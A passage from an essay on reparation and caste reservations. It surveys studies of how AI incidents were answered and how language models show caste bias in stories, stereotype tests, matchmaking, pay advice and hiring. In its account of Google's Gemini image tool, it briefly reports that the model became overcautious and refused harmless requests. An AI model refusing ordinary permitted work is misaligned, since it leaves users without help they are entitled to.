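The estimates have gaps because the records contain no credit scores, lenders use different rules, and people who never applied are missing. More fundamentally, the method measures what it costs to qualify for a loan today, not what anyone lost to redlining. In practice, it distributes money by need within a wronged group. A black family that lost a great deal but has since recovered would get nothing, while a recent immigrant from Nigeria could get $40,000.

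An Indian state could use the same calculation to set grants for Dalit farmers whom banks had refused. This would have one clear advantage over a quota, because taxpayers would bear the burden instead of the applicants just above the cutoff.

### Responses to 1,060 AI incidents

Companies and governments rarely go this far after an AI system causes harm. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, studied 1,060 incidents in a public database and sorted the responses by their goal:

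| Goal | Responses counted | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Public protest, statements by those responsible | 54% |
| Attribution | Investigations, lawsuits | 47% |
| Remedy | Punishment, compensation | 15% |
| Reform | Redesign, removal or withdrawal of a product, new laws or policies | 28% |

They related these goals to three theories of justice. All three share the goals of acknowledgement and attribution. Remedy is a goal of punitive justice, which imposes consequences on wrongdoers, and of restorative justice. Reform is a goal of transformative justice, which tries to change the conditions that allowed the harm.

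An incident can appear in more than one row, so the table implies that between 28% and 43% of incidents led to some remedy or reform. The figure for remedies is low even though it includes fines paid to the state. People received compensation in only 65 incidents, about 6%. The figure for acknowledgement even includes denials by companies. For example, after a crash involving its driver-assistance system, Tesla released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault.

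A language model did most of the coding. Its coding matched that of human coders on 87% of the responses and 79% of the people or organisations responsible for them. The database relies mainly on news reports, so it misses private settlements and quiet corrections. The main finding for restorative justice is that almost no response involved consulting the people harmed, and it would take a great many missed cases to change that.

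### Tattle's datasets on online abuse

An Indian civic technology group called Tattle involved people with first-hand experience of the harm. For *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) followed the group's work from April to December 2024 and interviewed 12 contributors and staff. One of the researchers also helped with the project, so the paper is partly an insider's account.

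Tattle built two datasets. The first lists more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, with labels for severity and kind of abuse, including caste abuse. The second contains 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing whether language models respond safely on hate and sex-related crimes. For the prompts, Tattle recruited 23 people, including social workers, journalists, fact-checkers and psychologists. Many belonged to marginalised communities or worked closely with them.

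The contributors influenced the labels and categories as well as individual entries. Those working on the slur list pointed out that some sexual insults also demean sex workers, and proposed adding "profession" as a label. Those working on the prompts wanted the category of sex-related crimes to cover sexual violence more broadly. Tattle paid them 1,200 rupees an hour, about ten times the usual rate in India, limited sessions to 90 minutes a week and offered counselling.

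Deciding who should control the datasets was harder. Tattle wondered whether to give them free to social media companies that had long neglected abuse in Indian languages. Most contributors left the choice to Tattle, and those who gave an opinion tended to favour sharing. One admitted this was unfair but said, "that is the reality that we've always lived in".

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues conclude that such datasets may reduce future harm but do not repair past harm, because contributors gain no power to hold the platforms accountable. Judged by the four requirements, Tattle gave people a voice, but in a project run by an organisation that had not harmed them. The companies whose platforms carried the abuse did not have to admit anything or agree to a remedy.

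### A welfare system that cut off Dalit households

Suppose an Indian state pays 1,000 rupees a month to each of 10,000 poor households, 2,000 of them Dalit. It buys software that cancels payments to households that share an address, on the assumption that they are making duplicate claims. Houses in the Dalit hamlets have no numbers, so whole lanes share one address. The software wrongly cuts off 300 Dalit households and 100 others, and the state discovers the mistake eight months later.

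A future quota would be a poor remedy. Every eligible household is entitled to the money, so there are no scarce places to divide. If the state reserved 20% of places for Dalits, it could fill them with new Dalit households and leave the original 300 without payments. If it instead capped the Dalit share of cancellations at 20%, it could comply by wrongly cutting off another 1,100 households from other castes.

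*Back payment* reaches the right people, including the 100 non-Dalit households. For each one:

payment = b × m + L

Here b is the monthly benefit, m is the number of months missed, and L is any further loss. The basic debt is 8,000 rupees per household, or 3.2 million in total. If a family borrowed 5,000 rupees for food at 3% simple interest a month, L is 1,200 rupees and the payment should be 9,200. The state has b and m in its records, but only the family can tell it about the loan. The sum remains owed until it is paid, just as an employer carries forward an unfilled reserved post, but this debt is owed to a particular household.

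A *hearing with changes to the system* could uncover problems that the records don't show. Families might explain that the cancellation notices went to phones they no longer had, or that a clerk refused to take their complaints. The state could then agree to let the software flag households but not cancel their payments, require an official to visit before any cancellation, and continue payments during an appeal. Engineers can write these rules into the program as constraints.

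| | Future quota | Back payment | Hearing with changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone admit the harm? | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Does someone answer for it? | No | Only by paying | Yes |
| Do the households have a say? | No | Only if the state asks about L | Yes |
| Do they accept the remedy? | Nobody asks | Nobody asks | Yes, if they reach an agreement |
| Do they get their money back? | No | Yes | Only if the agreement includes it |

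The state should therefore combine the hearing with back payment. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes recourse, which stops a harm, from repair, which corrects it, reparation, which compensates for it, and prevention, which keeps it from happening. Here the state would restart the payments, correct the addresses, pay the arrears and change the cancellation rule. It shouldn't wait for a hearing to restart the payments.

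Hopkins and colleagues also warn that responsibility is easily lost when several firms supply the data, models and software. The welfare department could blame the software company, which could blame the address records. The simplest solution is for the department to answer to the households, then recover the cost from its suppliers.

The hearing could fail if the people harmed do not feel free to speak. A facilitator at Enfold told The Third Eye about circles in which the women stayed silent. A Dalit labourer may be just as reluctant to criticise an official whose family employs him. The state could hold separate sessions and let families choose someone to speak for them. It should pay the arrears whether or not they attend, since otherwise they would have to pretend forgiveness to get money they are already owed.

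### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that "reparation" is too vague to guide an engineer. *Redress and worldmaking* (Zhang, 2023) notes that philosophers dispute its definition, and *Algorithmic Reparation* does not say how much extra weight an applicant should get. The welfare case shows that a remedy can be precise when the harm is recent and recorded. No similar formula exists for centuries of untouchability, and the housing study gives exact figures only because it answers an easier question.

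The wider public may also reject a remedy that the victims accept. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people. In hiring, liberals rated algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups as highly as algorithms that treated everyone alike. Conservatives rated the algorithms that favoured marginalised groups as badly as those that favoured the privileged. In bail decisions, opinion divided by race instead. People disagreed about who was marginalised, and telling them about past discrimination made no difference. Back payment may attract wider support because it depends on a proven error rather than a view of history, but the experiments didn't test this.

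A restorative process can also burden the people it is meant to help by making them relive what happened, attend meetings and explain their lives to officials. Some of the journalists who worked with Tattle had faced physical violence and did not see online abuse as their most pressing problem. Good pay and counselling reduce the burden, but the pay made Tattle's approach expensive, and the group doubted that anyone would fund it on a larger scale. In the welfare case, the state can find the 400 households itself and pay the basic sum without waiting for claims. It needs to ask families only about what isn't in its records, and they should be free to decline.

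The best-supported objection is that companies decide for themselves how to make amends. Xiao and colleagues found that compensation usually depended on a company's discretion or on legal negotiation, with little involvement from those harmed. A company can apologise, adjust its product and declare the matter closed. An obvious response is to let an outside body investigate and impose a remedy. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data, the US Federal Trade Commission secured a $5 billion fine and a 20-year order against Facebook. That prevented the company from setting its own punishment, but fines of this kind usually go to the government. For the outcome to be restorative, the regulator would also have had to ask the users what they wanted.

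## Caste and reservations in language models

A language model learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to predict one word after another. It can write a story, answer a legal question or score a job applicant. In 2022, researchers at Google called for language technology to conform to reservations, but they did not explain what a program that generates text could reserve. Other researchers have since measured how language models treat caste in stories, stereotypes, matchmaking, pay advice and hiring.

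### Caste in generated stories

For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half of the prompts asked it to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. The researchers matched those castes to the official categories and compared the results with census figures. In birth stories set in Uttar Pradesh, the general category's share was 54 percentage points above its share of the population. The gap was smallest in Odisha, at 34 points.

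They then showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. In Rajasthan and Odisha, asking for another birth story overcorrected, pushing the general category below its population share. In Uttar Pradesh, the same request did too little, and the general category stayed well above its share, by as much as 43 points.

Inter-caste marriages were far more common in the stories than in real life. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model may have picked the bride's and groom's castes independently. If a state's population were 30% general category, 45% OBC and 25% SC, random pairing would put about 65% of couples in different categories. The marriages may only show that the model treats caste as a label to fill in, though a reader could take them for a progressive message. For Odisha, the model invented 18% of the caste names, and stories about Adivasis often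 said "tribal" without naming a tribe.

Seth and colleagues suspect a "winner-take-all" effect. If 60% of the weddings in the training text were upper-caste, a program that always wrote the most likely version would write only upper-caste weddings. The researchers could not inspect the training text, so the explanation remains a conjecture, but it fits their finding that Muslims were almost absent from the stories, although they make up 14% of Indians and plenty of digital text describes their lives.

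### Stereotypes from indirect clues

A model that declines to judge "a Dalit" may still react to a hint. In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), Vedula, Anghan and colleagues gave 11 models short passages about a Person A and a Person B, with clues such as wearing a *janeu*, the sacred thread associated with Brahmins. The models then had to say, for example, which person was the criminal. When the passage did not contain the answer, the only correct response was "unknown". The bias score was:

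bias = (share of questions where the model names a person) × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

Suppose a model names a person in 80 of 100 questions, and 70 of those answers fit the stereotype while 10 don't. Its score is (70 − 10) / 100, or 0.60. The eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, averaged 0.60 on caste. The next-highest category, socio-economic status, averaged 0.43. Fairness instructions and five worked examples brought most categories close to zero, but caste only fell to 0.23. Two of the three closed models did at least as well without this help. Claude 4.5 Haiku also scored 0.23 on caste, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15.

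The caste clues are the least certain part of the test, because only ten people in India checked them. Vedula and colleagues also found that the bias nearly disappeared when the passage did contain the answer, with caste scores between 0.03 and 0.14.

*FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a broader test of 14 models and 85 identity groups. For instance, the models had to choose whether a Dalit or a Brahmin was more likely to have caused a problem at work when the story gave no evidence either way. The models linked Dalits and other marginalised groups to bad events more often than to good ones. Asking the models to explain their choices did not reliably reduce this bias.

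### Matchmaking and pay advice

Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Sima AIunty*, took 200 profiles from an Indian marriage website and changed only the caste and income. Five models rated each match from 1 to 10. From a Brahmin man's point of view, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano rated the social acceptability of a Kshatriya (warrior-caste) woman 2.7 points below that of a Brahmin woman. It rated a Dalit woman only 0.6 points below the Kshatriya woman. Most of the penalty therefore came from marrying outside the caste rather than from the other caste's rank. Moving from the highest income bracket to the lowest lowered the rating by only 0.3 points.

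The prompt asked for the view of someone "open to love" but from "a traditional family". Only about 5% of Indian marriages crossed caste lines in a 2012 survey that Naik and colleagues cite, so a low rating may accurately predict how such a family would react. A website that used the ratings to decide which profiles to show would still create a barrier to low-rated matches. The pattern also varied by model, with Alibaba's small Qwen model giving nearly uniform ratings and BharatGPT, an Indian model, rating Dalits lower.

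Pay advice gives a less clear picture of prejudice. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) put 39,150 questions to nine models, mostly about what salary, raise or fee an Indian technology worker should ask for. Otherwise identical questions named different castes, religions, regions, genders, disabilities or kinds of place. The answers differed by 20.2% on average, the equivalent of advising one person to ask for 900,000 rupees and another for 1.1 million. That average covers all six characteristics. These are the results for caste alone, in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English:

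| Model | Average caste gap, English | Average caste gap, Hinglish | Consistency of caste ranking, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 8.4% | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 6.6% | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.5% | 11.4% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.4% | 19.3% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.4% | 39.3% | 0.10 |
| Sarvam 105B | 38.3% | 35.6% | 0.09 |

The last column shows how consistently a model ranked the castes, from 0 if the orders had nothing in common to 1 if they were always the same. Sarvam 105B, another Indian model, had the widest gap in English, but its ranking of castes was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Rewording the question could also change the order completely. A large gap may therefore mean that a model's answers are unstable, not that it consistently undervalues Dalits. Unstable advice can still cost a Dalit engineer money, but a rule that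 favours Dalits would not make the advice stable.

### Surnames on job applications

For *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb created résumés for 14 jobs in India and tried 80 names on each, some with surnames they associated with SCs and STs. Four open-weight models scored the résumés. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between SC/ST surnames and others in scores or shortlisting.

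Individual scores could still differ sharply. After the researchers removed two required qualifications from a software résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Another model gave Sneha Yadav 78 and Sneha Jha 55. The study counted Nadar and Yadav as SC/ST surnames, although both communities are mostly OBC, which again shows that surnames identify caste poorly. Earlier Indian research has also produced conflicting results. Roy and colleagues cite one study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and another in which changing the names in interview transcripts had no significant effect.

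The type of test probably explains part of the disagreement. GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant surname effect in hiring, but it had a caste bias score of 0.41 in *ImplicitBBQ* even when the passage stated caste outright. A résumé gives the model evidence about the candidate, while an ambiguous passage leaves it little except stereotypes. A model that shows little bias in the hiring test may therefore still be biased in other tasks, and a high *ImplicitBBQ* score does not prove that an employer's software will reject Dalits.

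### When a model ranks applicants

A model that ranks applicants helps allocate scarce places, so a reservation can apply to its ranking in the usual way. The model scores the applicants, and a separate program applies the vertical rule to the scores.

The employer should count the reserved posts with a few lines of ordinary code rather than ask the language model to apply the quota. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for variety changed its stories by unpredictable amounts, but a law that reserves 15 posts requires exactly 15.

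The quota also cannot correct bad scores within a group. If a quirk in the model gives an SC applicant 55 instead of 78, another SC applicant takes the reserved post. The quota is still filled, but the first applicant has lost a job she may have deserved. Roy and colleagues found that all four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it was presented second. An employer therefore needs to test the model's scores as well as reserve posts.

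### Steering a model by the Constitution

*AMBEDKAR* (Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to build Indian constitutional principles into a model's writing. It uses two models. A small one drafts the text, and a second one checks the draft as it is written. The second model was trained on 10,000 questions and answers about Articles 14 to 17 of the Constitution, which cover equality and untouchability.

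The method intervenes at each word, or part of a word:

1. The drafting model proposes several likely continuations.
2. The program makes a second version of the prompt with a key word changed, such as "privileged" for "discriminated".
3. The checking model estimates how likely each continuation is after each version.
4. The program chooses the continuation whose probability changes least.

If p and q are a continuation's probabilities under the two versions, and m is their average, the change is:

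D = ½ p log(p/m) + ½ q log(q/m)

Suppose the prompt is about a candidate who feels discriminated against, and the next word could be "Dalit" or "teacher". "Dalit" has a probability of 30% after "discriminated" and 2% after "privileged", so D is about 0.07. "Teacher" has a probability of 5% after both, so D is zero, and the program writes "teacher" although "Dalit" was six times as likely. (The paper also gives a formula that balances D against how natural the word is, but the selection step it describes uses D alone.)

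Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured bias by removing caste names from news reports and asking models to fill in the blanks. Their method pairs a model that writes with a checker model trained on the Constitution. It cut the bias score for caste by an average of 15 percentage points when the two models came from different families and 23 points when they came from the same one, and it slowed writing by about 6%. Training on the Constitution seems to have contributed, since the average score was 31% with an untrained checker and 15% with a trained one.

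But the score counts a correct guess as bias. One of the reports described a community in Uttar Pradesh protesting against cuts to job quotas. A model that filled the blank with "Dalit", the right answer, scored 100% for bias, while one that wrongly guessed "Muslim" would have scored zero. The score does not distinguish between knowing which communities depend on quotas and despising them. In another example, the drafting model wrote that a Dalit candidate faced discrimination during an election. The corrected version had a teacher remark that "personal identity can influence public engagement in various ways", which removed the complaint of discrimination along with the stereotype.

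AMBEDKAR aims to make a model's text independent of caste, whereas a reservation makes a decision depend on it. For example, an SC student can compete for 55.5% of central college places, while a general-category student who is too well off for the EWS quota can compete for 40.5%. If both asked a chatbot which places they could compete for, giving them the same figure would misinform at least one of them. The checking model was trained on Articles 15 and 16, which allow the state to treat groups differently. AMBEDKAR might reduce slurs and stereotypes, but it doesn't reserve places for anyone, and if applied too widely it could hide the reasons for reservations.

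### Ten stories about Indian doctors

A model that writes text has no places to fill, so a reservation would have to set aside something else. It could be a share of the fictional characters the model creates, its training text, the jobs of building it, or the money spent on different languages. A more modest proposal would only require the model to answer questions about reservations accurately and respectfully.

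Consider a user who asks for ten stories, each about a different Indian doctor. The scarce thing is the main character's role, since each story has only one. No law divides these roles, so the company decides the mixture unless the user does. Reliable figures on doctors' castes are hard to find, but suppose that 8% are SC, 3% ST, 29% OBC and 60% from other communities. The company could follow those shares, follow the population, or deliberately favour the groups that fiction has neglected:

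| Basis for the ten stories | SC | ST | OBC | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present shares of doctors (invented) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Shares of the population | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Deliberate over-representation | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Present shares suit a user who wants a realistic picture of today's hospitals, but they reproduce the results of exclusion in fiction. They may also be close to the shares models already produce. Roy and colleagues asked four models to invent names for people in various occupations, and associated only 7.6% to 11.3% of the surnames with SCs and STs, who make up about 29% of the population.

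Matching population shares would suit a schoolbook meant to show every child that she could become a doctor, but in a report about medicine it would suggest that access was already equal. Over-representation is the closest of the three options to repair, because it makes up for earlier omissions, much as the government carries unfilled reserved posts forward. But it doesn't give any Dalit a medical degree, and nobody can say when it has made up for those omissions.

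The arithmetic also works only for a batch of stories, and most users ask for one. The company could pick the doctor's caste at random in each conversation, with a 20% chance of SC, but about 11% of users who asked for ten stories one at a time would still get no SC doctor. At the hypothetical current share of 8%, the figure would be 43%.

Readers must also be able to tell which doctor is from a Scheduled Caste. Surnames are an unreliable guide, and stating the doctor's caste makes the story about caste. A model could fill its quota with four Dalit doctors who all suffer humiliation while the Brahmin doctor makes the diagnosis, and a count of characters would not detect this.

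### Google's image generator

In 2024, a hidden rule about representation went badly wrong at Google. The company had tuned its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people in pictures, partly because image generators tended to produce white faces by default. In February, users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got pictures that included Black and Asian people in uniform. Others got pictures of non-white American founding fathers. Within days, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, and it began to restore it that August.

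Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, explained that the tuning had not allowed for requests that clearly should not show a range of people. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Showing a range of people was a reasonable goal for pictures of "a doctor" or "someone walking a dog". The failure came from applying that goal to every request without telling users.

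A caste quota for characters could fail in the same way. In 1930 Ambedkar's followers began a campaign to enter the Kalaram temple in Nashik, which barred them. A generated picture set in that year, with Dalits praying freely inside, would meet a representation target by hiding their exclusion. A company that wants varied characters should apply the quota only when a request leaves the characters' caste open. It should tell users when it has done so and let them ask for something else.

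### A share of the training text

A company could instead reserve part of the model's training text for Dalit and Adivasi writers. The company decides what to include, usually without consulting the writers. It can add Dalit autobiographies without deleting anything, but each text's weight in training is a share of the whole, so adding some texts reduces the influence of the others.

Suppose Dalit writers produced 5% of a collection about Indian life, and a company training a model on it wants their work to have 20% of the weight. If the company cannot find more of their work, it has to count each of their texts 4.75 times. The model may repeat the phrases of a few authors instead of learning from many. Those authors also may not have agreed to the use of their books.

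Counting text *about* Dalits would be easier but probably worse. News reports often mention them as victims of crime, so more such reports could strengthen the link between the word "Dalit" and violence. If the winner-take-all conjecture is right, even well-chosen text might not be enough. A model that always generated the most common kind of character would leave out a group that made up 20% of the characters in its training text, just as it would at 5%. Seth and colleagues conclude that companies may have to change both the training data and how models generate text.

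### A share of annotators and developers

The comparison with reservations is closest in the hiring of annotators and developers, because the scarce things being allocated are paid jobs. Annotators label examples that teach or test a model, such as by marking a sentence as abusive. Developers decide what to label and what to do with the results. A private company that reserved some of these jobs would have to choose the share itself and find a lawful way to apply it in each country where it hires.

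SC annotators can be included in a pool and still have little influence on its decisions. Suppose they make up 20% of a large pool, and random panels of five decide by majority vote whether a phrase is casteist. SC annotators would form the majority in only about 6% of panels. In the rest, the other members could outvote them on insults that only SC annotators recognise. The company could let people with direct experience of caste abuse define the categories, as the Indian group Tattle did with its contributors.

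A single company-wide percentage could also hide who has which job. A company could meet a 20% target for Dalits even if nearly all of them labelled abusive content for low pay while others designed the model. To prevent this, it would need separate shares for each grade, as public employers have.

Tests of bias also depend on who makes them. Nawale and colleagues collected stereotypes from 22 people with different regions, languages and communities. Five sociologists reviewed the list. To check their caste clues, Vedula and colleagues recruited people by country, which doesn't guarantee a mixture of castes.

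### Investment in neglected languages

Language technology has limited money, computing time and skilled speakers, and governments, companies and donors decide how to divide them. The Constitution lists 22 languages for official recognition, but only two of them, Santali and Bodo, are mainly Adivasi languages. Bhili is not on the list, although about 10.4 million people reported it as their mother tongue in the 2011 census.

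Dividing the budget by number of speakers would not help Bhili much. The language would get 0.86% of the money, but recording speech and compiling a dictionary cost roughly as much for a small language as for a large one. A guaranteed minimum for each language, plus extra money according to need, would make more sense.

The greater risk is mistaking language for caste. A better Tamil model helps Tamil Brahmins as well as Tamil Dalits, and may learn the prejudices of Tamil newspapers. Nair and colleagues found that switching from English to Hinglish narrowed the caste gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 and widened it for DeepSeek V3.2. Two models built for India, BharatGPT and Sarvam 105B, also did poorly in the matchmaking and pay tests. These are good reasons to test for caste bias in every language, but not to stop investing in models for Indian languages, because a Bhil farmer who can't use a chatbot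 at all doesn't benefit from its fairness in English.

### How a model should discuss reservations

The proposal that language models give accurate and respectful answers is the easiest to justify, because a good answer for one user takes nothing from another and no shares have to be set. The company sets the model's instructions, but the model should report the law as Parliament, governments and courts determine it.

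The most likely failure is an outdated answer. A model whose training ended before March 2026 may tell an OBC applicant that his mother's company salary alone puts him in the creamy layer, a position the Supreme Court rejected that month. The model should look up the current rule, give its date and say what the government has yet to settle. It should also ask which state or institution he is applying to, since the OBC lists differ.

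It is harder to say whether a model should *defend* reservations. The best argument that it should is that neutrality can favour the powerful. A Dalit student who asks about her college place should not have to read a debate about whether she deserves it. The Constitution also opposes caste hierarchy, and a model that presented untouchability as one respectable view among several would misrepresent both the law and the harm.

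That argument supports a firm position on equal dignity, but not on every quota. The Constitution permits but does not require reservations in colleges and jobs, so a citizen can oppose a particular quota without rejecting the Constitution. Supporters of reservations also disagree among themselves about the creamy layer, subdivision and poverty. ChatGPT had 73 million daily users in India by December 2025, according to figures that Nair and colleagues cite. If it promoted one position on quotas to all of them, a foreign company would be campaigning in an Indian political dispute.

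A model should state the law plainly and present the moral dispute over reservations when a user asks about it. If she asks only how to claim a reserved place, it should tell her. If she asks for an essay for or against reservations, it can write either.

A model that presents both sides of a dispute should still weigh factual claims by the evidence. If a user says that reservations have ruined the railways, the model should reply that Deshpande and Weisskopf found no significant loss of productivity but could not prove a gain. If a user says that Dalits are naturally less able, the model should reply that this is false and not treat it as one side of the dispute, because it is a claim about people, not an argument about policy.

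Developers can test a language model for caste bias by asking it the same questions while posing as a Dalit, an OBC and a Brahmin user. The model should give each user the same arguments and evidence in the same tone, but the places it says they can apply for should differ, because the law sets different eligibility for each group.
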